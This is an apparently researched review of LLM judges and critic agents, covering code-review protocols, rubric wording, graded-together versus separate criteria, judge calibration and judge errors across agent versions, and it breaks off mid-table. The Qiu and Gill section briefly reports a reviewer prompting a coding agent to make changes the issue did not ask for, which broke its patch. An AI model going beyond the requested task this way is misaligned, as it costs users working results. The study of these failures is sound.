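Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested several ways of reviewing code on 105 programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The agent solved 77% without review, 77% with one reviewer, and 75% when it received comments from two independent reviewers together. The difference is about two problems, so the second reviewer may have had no effect.

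The agent did better, at 87%, when the second evaluator reviewed the first one's review. This critic checked whether each reported bug was real and whether the reviewer had missed any. The two exchanged comments until they agreed, for at most five rounds, while the code stayed unchanged. The agent then received one agreed review instead of two separate ones. It could also revise its code and have it reviewed again, whereas the agents with one or two independent reviewers revised only once, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

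Agreement between the reviewer and the critic did not guarantee a good review. Qiu and Gill compared the comments with those of human reviewers on 100 real code changes, using F1, a score that combines how many comments were right with how many human comments they covered. The pair scored 0.457, below the single reviewer's 0.495. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in.

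Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts. A critic who disagrees must now cite code that contradicts the reviewer or mark the objection as a concern, and the reviewer must answer a concern by citing code. The change raised the score to 0.533. They wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

The method also helped on 500 real software issues, where the agent solved 75.2% with it and 71.6% without review, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It can also lead an agent to make changes the task doesn't require. In one case, the reviewer asked about a situation that the issue did not mention, the critic allowed the question, and the agent made extra changes. Its patch failed, while the agent without a reviewer solved the issue.

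### One issue at a time, referees and stopping rules

A reviewer can avoid giving competing instructions by raising only one issue at a time. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic for coding agents that works this way. The critic records each issue in a note with a fixed condition for closing it. While the note is open, the critic can refine its advice but can't raise another issue. Before the agent sees a note, an audit checks whether the evidence supports it and whether the correction is necessary. A second audit closes the note only when the original problem is gone, since an agent can follow the advice without fixing the problem.

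The table shows the percentage of tasks that one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, solved on three tests of command-line work and software engineering.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Opera without the audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

Removing the audits eliminated about two-thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. These results don't show the effect of the one-issue-per-review rule, because both versions of Opera follow it. Even with that rule, the agent could receive a later note to undo an earlier correction.

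The audits screen one critic's complaints but don't choose between reviewers who disagree. Qiu and Gill tested a method for resolving such disagreements, called MARS, in which a referee agent combines three independent reviews into one decision. The agent being reviewed solved 82% of the programming problems with MARS and 75% with two reviewers and no referee. MARS also had a third reviewer and allowed a second round, so the referee's contribution is unclear.

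Even screened feedback can do harm. With the critic, the stronger agents in the Opera experiments solved more tasks that they had always failed without it, but they also failed more tasks that they had always solved without it.

A stopping rule limits how long an agent can keep revising without making progress. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third revision, when the average share of checks passed was 83.1%. It was 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. The small final drop is weak evidence that later revisions do harm, because runs ended as soon as they passed every check, which left the harder runs in the later averages. Stopping at the first broken check would be premature, since more than a third of broken checks were later fixed. A developer could instead save every version and submit the one that passes the most checks, but this treats all checks as equally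 important.

An explicit priority order removes that problem. If safety ranks above brevity, the agent can add the paracetamol warning, cut the sentences about fever, and stop, because it isn't allowed to remove the warning to satisfy the remaining complaint about length. None of these studies tested such an order. A priority order could also do harm if the checks are compatible, because the agent might abandon the lower-ranked one when a better revision would have met both.

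Controlled studies that give an agent deliberately contradictory reviews are hard to find. Bui's use of mixed feedback comes closest, but the feedback came from one simulated user and each complaint was either valid or mistaken, whereas two reviewers with incompatible criteria can both be right. A direct test would give some agents two comments that a single revision could satisfy, and the rest two comments that are impossible to satisfy together. Researchers could then record whether each agent followed the latest comment, alternated between versions, or reported that it could not satisfy both.

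## How should a rubric be written so that different judges apply it alike?

Judges can disagree because a criterion leaves too much for them to decide. Suppose the only criterion in a rubric for the paracetamol question is "The answer is safe and helpful." Each judge has to decide what counts as safe, what counts as helpful, and which verdict to give an answer that is only one of the two. A developer can remove these choices by splitting the criterion, naming the evidence, fixing the scale, adding examples, stating the exceptions, and saying which criterion has priority. Experiments support some of these steps better than others.

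### Splitting the criterion

The first draft is split into two criteria, "The answer is safe" and "The answer is helpful". Judges then no longer have to give a single verdict on an answer that is helpful but unsafe, and the developer can see which quality is missing. Splitting also guards against a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which judges passed answers that supplied only part of what a criterion required.

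However, splitting a criterion doesn't reliably bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges of school essays and instruction following. People had already scored the same texts, overall and criterion by criterion. The researchers changed only the judges' instructions and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how closely the judges' scores agreed with people's.

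The essays came from three writing tasks with 13 separate criteria, which gives 26 comparisons for the two judges. A judge agreed with people more closely on the single criterion than on the overall score in only five of them. Four of the five involved GPT-4o and a task with an especially complicated overall rubric, so splitting the rubric may help most when one score covers many decisions. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate yes-or-no questions. That comparison is imperfect because people gave the overall scores on a five-point scale.

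Agreement fell further when the researchers combined the judge's separate essay scores. They ranked one essay above another only if it did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. On the complicated task, tau with people's overall scores was 0.437 for GPT-4o's overall scores, but 0.279 for the rankings from this rule. On the other two tasks it fell by 0.03 and 0.04. The rule is strict, since a lower score on just one criterion stops an essay from ranking above another. The rubrics also didn't match, since the overall one excluded spelling and grammar while one of the separate criteria covered them.

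### Naming the evidence and fixing the scale

"Safe" and "helpful" still mean whatever a judge takes them to mean. The developer can replace each with something a judge can find in the text:

- The answer warns against taking other medicines that contain paracetamol.
- The answer states the most that an adult may take in 24 hours.

Judges seem to agree more on criteria of this kind. When *Autorubric* tested judges on reports about AI research, they disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% for criteria that asked for lists or depth of detail. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had five models apply 56 general rules, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Neither result proves that rewording a criterion would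 help, because the criteria that need interpretation may also concern harder questions. Replacing "helpful" with one fact leaves out most of what makes an answer helpful, so a real rubric would need more criteria.

The next choice is the scale, and here each criterion is either met or not met. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on reports by research agents. Nine people and three LLM judges graded the reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each criterion. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, which gives rare verdicts as much influence as common ones. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts and rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when they merged "partly satisfied" into "not satisfied".

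Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. But most of the rise in agreement could come from having fewer options, which adds about 0.17 by chance if the verdicts are equally common. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026), judges that did well overall were not always equally reliable on the rarer verdicts "partial" and "no", which is another reason to be wary of a middle verdict. If partial credit matters, a common solution is to split the criterion again instead of adding a level.

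### Adding examples

The warning criterion also needs an example answer that passes and one that fails. "Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so don't take them together" passes, but "Be careful with other medicines" fails because it doesn't say which medicines or why. A failing example is most useful when it comes close to passing, since judges often accept a related idea in place of the specific claim.

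Huynh and colleagues tested several changes to the examples. For the essays, the table counts only statistically significant changes in agreement with people. For instruction following, none of the changes in agreement was significant.

| Change | Task | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples and background added to separate criteria | Essays (13 criteria) | Higher on 13 | Higher on 2, lower on 3 |
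| Three examples added to separate questions | Instruction following | 0.464 to 0.471 | 0.445 to 0.426 |
| Three examples added to the overall rubric | Instruction following | 0.536 to 0.585 | 0.470 to 0.578 |
| 10 to 18 examples cut to three in the overall rubric | Essays (3 tasks) | Lower on 2, higher on 1 | Higher on 1 |

GPT-4o's tau on the essay criteria rose by between 0.01 and 0.11, while Llama's fell by up to 0.04. A developer who uses a panel of judges therefore has to test each rubric edit on every judge, because the same edit may bring one judge closer to human ratings and move another further away. The relevance of the examples may also matter. The example essays answered the same writing task as the essay being judged, but the examples for instruction following came with different questions.

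Explanations may matter more than the number of examples. With fewer examples, GPT-4o did worse on the two tasks where the original examples included explanations of their scores, and better on the third task, where they didn't. The third task's rubric was also more specific, so the experiment doesn't show which factor caused the difference.

Who wrote the examples made a much larger difference in ResearchRubrics. Macro F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.04 when people added a few short examples in brackets, but fell by 0.15 to 0.22 when a language model rewrote each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. With two possible verdicts, the rewritten criteria scored between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing if the verdicts were equally common.

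Sharma and colleagues think the model's additions changed what the criteria meant. If people had graded by the original wording, a judge that applied the new wording correctly would still have disagreed with them. The published figures match those of a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cover one method of elaboration. They give good reason to check a model's edits against the original criterion, but they don't show that models can't write rubrics.

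### Exceptions and priorities

Even a precise criterion can lead to the wrong verdict in unusual cases. For example, if the user mentions liver disease, referring them to a doctor or pharmacist may be better than giving the standard daily limit, so the rubric should allow a referral.

Some exceptions concern how to read the rubric. The HealthBench grading prompt in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes two such rules. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", an answer doesn't have to mention all of them. If a criterion describes a fault, such as "contains inaccuracies", an answer meets the criterion only if it has that fault. Without the second rule, one judge might mark the criterion as met to show that an accurate answer passed, while another marked it as not met.

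The last step is to say which criterion has priority. ResearchRubrics labels criteria with weights of 4 or 5 as mandatory, but it still adds up the weights, so optional criteria can make up for a mandatory one. The paracetamol rubric uses a gate instead:

| Criterion | Met | Not met | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking other medicines that contain paracetamol | "Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so don't take them together." | "Be careful with other medicines." | None |
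| States the most that an adult may take in 24 hours | "No more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours." | "Don't take too much." | If the user mentions liver disease, a referral to a doctor or pharmacist is enough |

*Priority: an answer that doesn't meet the warning criterion scores 0, whatever else it meets.*

The reply that divided the three judges at the start would score 0 under this rubric, because it gives the daily limit but no warning. Stating exceptions and priorities is largely a convention among rubric writers, and experiments that add only one of the two and measure agreement are hard to find.

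### How physicians wrote and checked HealthBench

Experts can still disagree after writing a rubric carefully. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as appropriate escalation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for faults.

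Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. To check these, at least two physicians judged whether a response met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5%. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic.

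This check doesn't cover the criteria for individual conversations, which make up most of the rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 85% of the criteria in its sample were specific to one conversation.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of the disagreements. Differences between the 34 criteria explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgement did divide them more, but the effect was small. Missing information had a clearer effect:

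| Conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

A rubric could therefore specify what judges should assume when a conversation leaves out something important, such as the user's age. Nobody has tested this on HealthBench, and the three categories together explained only about 3% of the variation.

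Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't remove the limit on agreement. Their data don't fully support this, because they compared 34 finished criteria with one another, not a vague criterion with a precise version of it. But disagreement among people does limit how well a judge can match them. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau with people's average overall score was 0.792 when all three raters gave the same score, but 0.220 when all three gave different ones.

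### Grading criteria together or one at a time

A judge can grade all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request. This choice had the largest effect in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues. On instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people (tau) was 0.167 when it answered all the questions together and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445 when it answered them separately. The judges said "yes" too often when they answered the questions together.

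The difference was smaller on the essays. Separate requests raised agreement significantly in 17 of 26 comparisons and lowered it in four, all with GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which a judge forms an early impression of a text and scores the remaining criteria to match.

Liao and colleagues found a related effect, in which judges were more lenient when given a long list of rules. They gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge checked each rule in a separate request, then all 57 in one request. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the agent suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked the whole list.

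Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, almost always a lower one. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be warm", but judges also became more lenient about some of the rules that the Model Spec ranks highest.

The researchers also compared the judge's verdict on the whole list with its separate verdicts. They count a judge as inconsistent on a conversation if:

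verdict on the full list ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

A violation counted as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and no violation as 0. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40 to 80% with all 57.

Part of this rise may come simply from making more checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its separate checks, and the mistakes were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so the judges may have been too lenient with the full list, too strict with single rules, or both. But the number of checks doesn't explain the lower violation rates for individual rules, so the list did change how the judges applied them.

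When the judges had to write a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the verdicts they had just written. But those verdicts on each rule differed from the ones the judges gave when they saw each rule alone, so the judges were not simply losing track of their own verdicts.

Shorter lists can have a similar effect, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference* calls rubric interference. Its experiments used at most ten criteria per answer. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or separately, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference between the two methods. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, verdicts also changed when the researchers reordered the criteria or added irrelevant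 ones from other conversations.

Interference between criteria can make a judge stricter as well as more lenient. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them separately. When it graded them together, it gave the answer 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support.

### Training the judge or rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest required judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. This made three judges more consistent and two less so.

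Liao and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, giving it a higher reward when its verdict on the full list of rules matched the one implied by its separate checks of each rule. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% of those on individual rules. It also learned to match any mistakes in the separate checks. Liao and colleagues say that a developer could equally train the separate checks to match the full-list verdict.

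The third remedy, RuleForge, revises the rules and leaves the judge unchanged. One model rewrites the rules to remove ambiguity, while another looks for conversations in which they are still ambiguous. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the two versions with the highest training reward. The judge became consistent on 17.8% of conversations with one version and 21.4% with the other, and became inconsistent on about 4%.

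Both versions had gained exemptions and an explicit order of priority, which gives some support to the last two steps of the paracetamol rewrite. The experiment doesn't show how much each addition contributed. The original problem appeared even when Liao and colleagues kept OpenAI's hierarchy of rules, so an order of priority isn't enough by itself. They recommend that people check any rules RuleForge produces.

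The training method in *Mitigating Rubric Interference*, called SARA, also uses the judge's separate verdicts as its standard. It works as follows:

1. The judge grades all the criteria in one request and writes an analysis of each.
2. A program divides the text into one part per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each part with only the matching criterion in view, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word.
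4. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards the copy's.

On ResearchQA, the share of criteria that received the same verdict whether judged together or separately rose from 71–77% to 85–91% across four models. On HealthBench, it rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for three models but fell from 88.7% to 88.1% for Qwen3-32B.

The paper reports that this consistency didn't reduce the quality of the verdicts, measured by agreement with GPT-4.1. That holds for three of the four models when they graded the HealthBench criteria together. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest Qwen model, agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%, even though its own verdicts became more consistent.

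### When separate requests are worth the cost

Both training methods treat separate verdicts as better, but the evidence that they are better is mixed. The figures below show how often each model agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench before SARA training.

| Model | Criteria graded separately | Criteria graded together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
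| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

The two smaller models agreed with GPT-4.1 more when they graded the criteria together. Huynh and colleagues compared the judges with people, and their results favour separate requests more clearly, but they tested two older models.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference* acknowledges that separate requests can also remove useful context. If a criterion applies only under a certain condition, a judge that grades it alone may not check that condition unless the developer writes it into the criterion, as Lv and colleagues did. The judge also needs to see any relevant exceptions and priorities. In each separate check, Liao and colleagues included the rules about how to apply other rules, along with any rule that the tested one mentioned.

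The other drawback is the number of requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria to grade 3,474 answers, or about 12 requests per answer. If an agent writes 16 responses to each prompt during training, grading them with an 11-criterion rubric would take 176 requests per prompt, compared with 16 if the judge graded the criteria together. Each request also repeats the conversation and the answer.

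A developer could limit the cost by using separate requests only for criteria that can reject an answer on their own, such as the paracetamol warning, and grading the rest together. Grading a small sample both ways would show how often the verdicts change. If they change often, people would need to grade some of the disputed answers, because the comparison can't show which verdict is right.

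## How are judges calibrated, and how are their scores kept comparable?

Judges can read a rubric the same way and still differ in how generously they score. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 12 school science units on the same nine rubric items, each from 0 to 3. The average score was 2.96 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.81 from GPT-4o and 2.18 from Claude Sonnet 4. If a school compared a unit graded by Gemini with one graded by Claude, the difference in scores could come entirely from the judges.

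### What subtracting a judge's average repairs

The simplest way to correct for severity is to shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so that every judge has the same average:

adjusted score = score − judge's average + average of all judges

The three models' overall average is 2.65, so the correction lowers Gemini's scores by 0.31 and GPT-4o's by 0.16, and raises Claude's by 0.47. The table shows this correction applied to the scores for a lesson in which students design insulation to keep a cup of water warm.

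| | Gemini | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all units | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.18 |
| Score for the insulation lesson | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjusted score | 2.69 | 1.84 | 1.47 |

The gap between Gemini and Claude falls from 2 points to 1.2, and the remainder comes from how they judged this particular lesson. Claude criticised the lesson for not requiring students to explain why their design worked, while Gemini gave it credit because students analysed real temperature data and revised their models. Adjusting the scores cannot settle whether the rubric requires an explicit explanation.

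The correction also can't restore distinctions that a judge never made. Gemini's average implies that at most about five of its 108 scores were below 3, so nearly all its scores are still tied after the adjustment, at 2.69 instead of 3.

The correction also doesn't show which judge was right. Two science education experts accepted 87.1% of Gemini's scores, 84.3% of GPT-4o's and 37.0% of Claude's, which suggests that Claude was too strict. But He and colleagues chose all 12 units for their high quality, so a judge that gave every item a 3 would probably have done about as well as Gemini. The experts also reviewed the models' scores without first giving their own, which may have influenced them. They accepted 81.6% of Claude's written reasoning, so they often agreed with its observations but not its scores.

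Subtracting averages is fair only if the judges graded the same work, or work of similar quality. If Gemini had graded the best units and Claude the worst, part of the gap between their averages would have reflected a real difference in quality, and the correction would have removed it. The same problem arises when one judge grades an old version of an agent and another grades the new one.

### The many-facet Rasch model

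Test designers have a statistical model for separating a judge's severity from the quality of the work. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results with two terms, the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. John Linacre extended it in 1989 to cover further influences, or facets, including the judge. For pass/fail verdicts, the many-facet Rasch model is:

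log(probability of a pass / probability of a fail) = quality − difficulty − severity

- Quality belongs to the answer. A better answer is more likely to pass every criterion, whoever grades it.
- Difficulty belongs to the criterion. Fewer answers pass a difficult criterion, even with a lenient judge.
- Severity belongs to the judge. A severe judge is less likely to pass any answer on any criterion.

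All three terms use the same scale, and when they add up to 0 the answer has a 50% chance of passing. Suppose an answer to the paracetamol question has a quality of 1. Stating the dose is an easy criterion (−1), and warning about other medicines is a hard one (1). One judge is lenient (−1) and the other severe (1). The model gives these chances of a pass:

| Criterion | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
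|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 95% | 73% |
| Warns about other medicines | 73% | 27% |

The judges differ by two units of severity on both criteria, but that difference changes the chance of a pass by 22 percentage points on the dose and 46 on the warning. The dose criterion is easier, and nearly every answer passes it, which leaves less room for the judges to differ. A correction that shifts every pass rate by the same number of points would therefore be too large for the dose or too small for the warning.

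For a scale with several levels, the model has an extra term for each step:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − step k

The step term allows for the possibility that moving from 2 to 3 is harder than moving from 0 to 1.

A program estimates all the terms together by searching for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The judges don't all have to grade every answer, but the sets of answers they grade have to overlap. If one judge grades answers 1 to 60 and another grades answers 41 to 100, the 20 answers they share show which judge is more severe. The program can then estimate the quality of all 100 answers on one scale. Without overlap, it could not distinguish a severe judge from a weak set of answers.

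The model assumes that a judge's severity is constant, but an LLM judge may be strict about safety and lenient about tone. A developer can check for this by looking for verdicts that the model predicts badly, or allow for it by estimating a separate severity for each criterion, which takes more data. The model also gives each answer a single quality value, so it fits poorly when answers that do well on accuracy tend to do badly on brevity. Like Dawid and Skene's model of judges' error rates, the basic version assumes that one judge's mistakes don't make another's more likely.

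The model also estimates each judge's severity only relative to the other judges. If every judge on a panel is equally lenient, that leniency shows up in the estimates as better answers or easier criteria. To detect this, the developer needs some answers whose correct scores are already known.

### A procedure from human marking

Organisations that mark essays and exams have long used such answers, called anchors, to train and check their markers. A developer can adapt the usual procedure for LLM judges:

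1. Build an anchor set. Experts choose answers that cover the whole scale, including borderline cases, and agree on a score and a reason for each.
2. Run practice grading. Each judge grades some of the anchors, and the developer compares the results with the agreed scores.
3. Test each judge on anchors that played no part in the practice.
4. Double-score a sample of new answers. Two judges grade each one without seeing the other's verdict.
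5. Adjudicate the splits. Someone with authority over the rubric decides each disputed case and records why.
6. Revise the rubric when several splits have the same cause, then regrade the answers that the change affects.
7. Recheck the judges at intervals, and whenever something in the evaluation changes.

Suppose a criterion requires an answer about paracetamol to warn about other medicines that contain it. Two judges disagree about whether "ask a pharmacist before taking other medicines" meets the criterion. The adjudicator decides that it doesn't, because it doesn't mention medicines that contain paracetamol. The developer then adds the quoted advice to the rubric as an example that doesn't pass. Otherwise, the judges would probably disagree again about the next similar answer.

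A human marker remembers the discussion of a mistake made in practice, but an LLM judge starts each request afresh, so the developer has to put the correction into the prompt or train the model on it. The judge may then do well on the practice anchors because its prompt describes them, so the test needs separate anchors. Double scoring needs a second judge that can make different mistakes, because running the same model twice mainly measures how consistent it is with itself.

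A developer can measure a judge's severity more precisely with a larger anchor set. If the differences between the judge's scores and the agreed scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer can estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 points with 25 anchors and about 0.2 points with 100 (95% intervals). A developer could detect a gap as large as Claude's with a small set, but might miss the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o.

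Many published checks cover only part of the procedure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) presents a benchmark that uses LLM judges for three of its measures. Five experts regraded a sample of each judge's decisions without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had produced the answer. On all three measures, the judges' agreement with the experts fell within the range found between pairs of experts. This test is useful, but the range includes the pair that agreed least, so a judge can pass while agreeing with the experts less than most of them agree with one another.

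Adjudication doesn't guarantee that later verdicts will agree. For example, the kappa between Im's two annotators on policy compliance was no higher after they settled on a rule. Experts may also differ too much to produce reliable anchors. The two experts in *Judging the Judges* had a kappa of only about 0.29 on the physical science units. One gave a lesson on balancing sculptures a 3 because students tested and revised their ideas, and the other gave it a 1 because nothing prompted students to use concepts such as force. Averaging these scores into an anchor of 2 would calibrate judges to a standard that neither expert holds.

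### Keeping the criteria that judges apply consistently

A developer can also remove the criteria that judges apply inconsistently, instead of adjusting the judges. An earlier method for financial reports kept a criterion only if all the judges agreed on every output. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule is too strict. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of verdicts, they all agree on a given output about 86% of the time, but on all of ten outputs only 21% of the time. The rule would therefore discard nearly four-fifths of the criteria even if they were all clear. In practice, it kept 25.5% of them with three judges and ten systems.

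CalibratedRubric gives each criterion a score for how consistently the judges apply it:

measurability = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + outputs graded)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the score from reaching 0 or 1 after only a few outputs. Suppose three judges grade 15 reports. If they all agree on a criterion for 13 reports, it scores 14/17, or 0.82. If they all agree for 12, it scores 13/17, or 0.76. At 0.80, the strictest threshold in the experiments, the method keeps the first criterion and drops the second. A majority vote then decides the verdict on each remaining criterion.

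The table shows the kappa between the majority verdicts and a set of reference verdicts, before and after filtering at that threshold.

| Task | Source of the reference verdicts | Criteria kept | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | Language model | 286 of 624 | 0.851 | 0.971 |
| Financial evidence | Language model | 81 of 195 | 0.883 | 0.973 |
| Legal work | People | Not reported | 0.604 | 0.743 |

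The legal result is the most informative because the reference verdicts came from people. But the judges' verdicts stayed the same and the second figure covers fewer criteria, presumably easier ones, so the result doesn't show that the judges improved. Chen and colleagues also found only a weak correlation in the legal data between a criterion's measurability and how well the judges agreed with people on it (0.13, compared with 0.59 and 0.56 in the financial data).

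Filtering did not remove differences in severity either. The LLM judges passed 55.6% to 62.9% of the legal verdicts, while people passed 47.1%. Chen and colleagues propose a version that estimates each judge's error rates from human-labelled examples, but did not test it. The version they tested needs at least three judges, and with two it had no additional benefit on medical and general writing tasks.

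The method then selects a smaller set of criteria with a relative of the Rasch model, which has terms for an agent's ability, a criterion's difficulty and how sharply the criterion separates strong agents from weak ones. It has no term for the judge's severity. It favours criteria that provide the most information about which agent is better:

information = sharpness² × probability of a pass × probability of a fail

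Choosing criteria this way requires less grading. On the financial decision tasks, it took 49 criteria to reproduce the ranking from a separate half of the rubric to the target accuracy, while random selection took 131.

Both steps could remove the most important criteria from a safety rubric. If judges keep disagreeing about whether an answer gives the necessary warnings, the filter drops that criterion, and the results no longer show the disagreement. A critical check that nearly every agent passes is also of little use for ranking them. With equal sharpness, a criterion that half the answers pass provides about five times as much information as one that 95% pass, and CalibratedRubric also uses this information to set the weights. Chen and colleagues note that safety-critical tasks need an objective based on the consequences of violations, but they leave testing it to future work. A developer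 could use low scores to find criteria that need rewording, and keep critical checks whatever their score.

### Why calibration expires

A calibration applies to one judge, using one prompt and rubric, on one kind of answer. The judge's severity can change when a provider updates the model or a developer edits the rubric. Regrading the anchors will usually reveal this, but not a change in the agent, because the anchors are old answers.

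*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested what happens when the judge stays the same and the agents differ. It used 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, all built with the same simple agent program but mostly with different models. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read 250 issues and each agent's proposed patch, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The project's own tests had already shown whether it did.

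The judges passed many patches that had failed the tests, and the rate varied enormously between agents:

| Judge | Failed patches passed, median agent | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

Judges were more likely to pass failed patches from stronger agents. The researcher compared different agents' failed patches for the same issues, so that differences in which issues each agent failed would not distort the result. The correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges passed its failed patches averaged 0.82. Judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 points higher than those from the weaker half. A follow-up on the same issues, with eight agents built on a different program, found the same pattern.

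This is likely because a stronger agent's mistakes look more like correct work. However, the study shows only an association, and the tests are an imperfect standard. Some patches that failed them may have been acceptable, and no independent human reviewers have yet checked the disputed patches.

This pattern can make a common correction backfire. If a developer knows how often a judge passes correct and failed work, the true success rate is:

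true rate = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for failed work) / (pass rate for correct work − pass rate for failed work)

Suppose two versions of an agent each solve half of their tasks, but the newer version's failed attempts look more like successes. The developer has measured the judge's errors only on the older version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 50% | 50% |
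| Correct work that the judge passes | 80% | 80% |
| Failed work that the judge passes | 40% | 50% |
| Judge's overall pass rate | 60% | 65% |
| Rate after correction with the old version's figures | 50% | 62.5% |

The new version has not improved, but it appears 5 points better without the correction and 12.5 points better with it. The formula divides by 0.4, the difference between the judge's two pass rates, which multiplies the error by 2.5. Gemini's median rates in the coding experiment imply a divisor of about 0.25, which would multiply the error by four.

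Across 20 pairs of agent versions and three judges, reusing the old version's calibration raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this comes from sampling error, which the division also enlarges.

The uncorrected judges were still useful for a rough ranking. Their rankings of the 35 agents correlated with the tests' rankings at 0.71 to 0.79. Their verdicts on whether a new version was better differed from the test results in 11 of 60 cases, but no judge confidently preferred a version that was significantly worse on the tests. In eight of the 11 cases, a judge found a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive. In one of those eight, GPT-6 Sol rated a new configuration 9.6 points better, although the configuration's success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points.

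A judge can also penalise a new version for something the standard does not count. On a customer-service benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it marked down a procedural habit that had no effect on the official score.

*Frozen Judges* recommends a paired audit, in which people or tests grade both versions of the agent on the same sample of tasks and the developer uses those labels to correct the judge's comparison. The judge adds little once the labels exist; with 80 labelled tasks from the coding benchmark, its verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%. A recheck therefore needs the old anchors, to show whether the judge has changed, and newly labelled answers from the current agent, to show whether the judge's error rates still hold.

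### What to record with a score

Two scores are comparable only if the same procedure produced them, or if someone has measured the effect of the differences. A developer should therefore record at least the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
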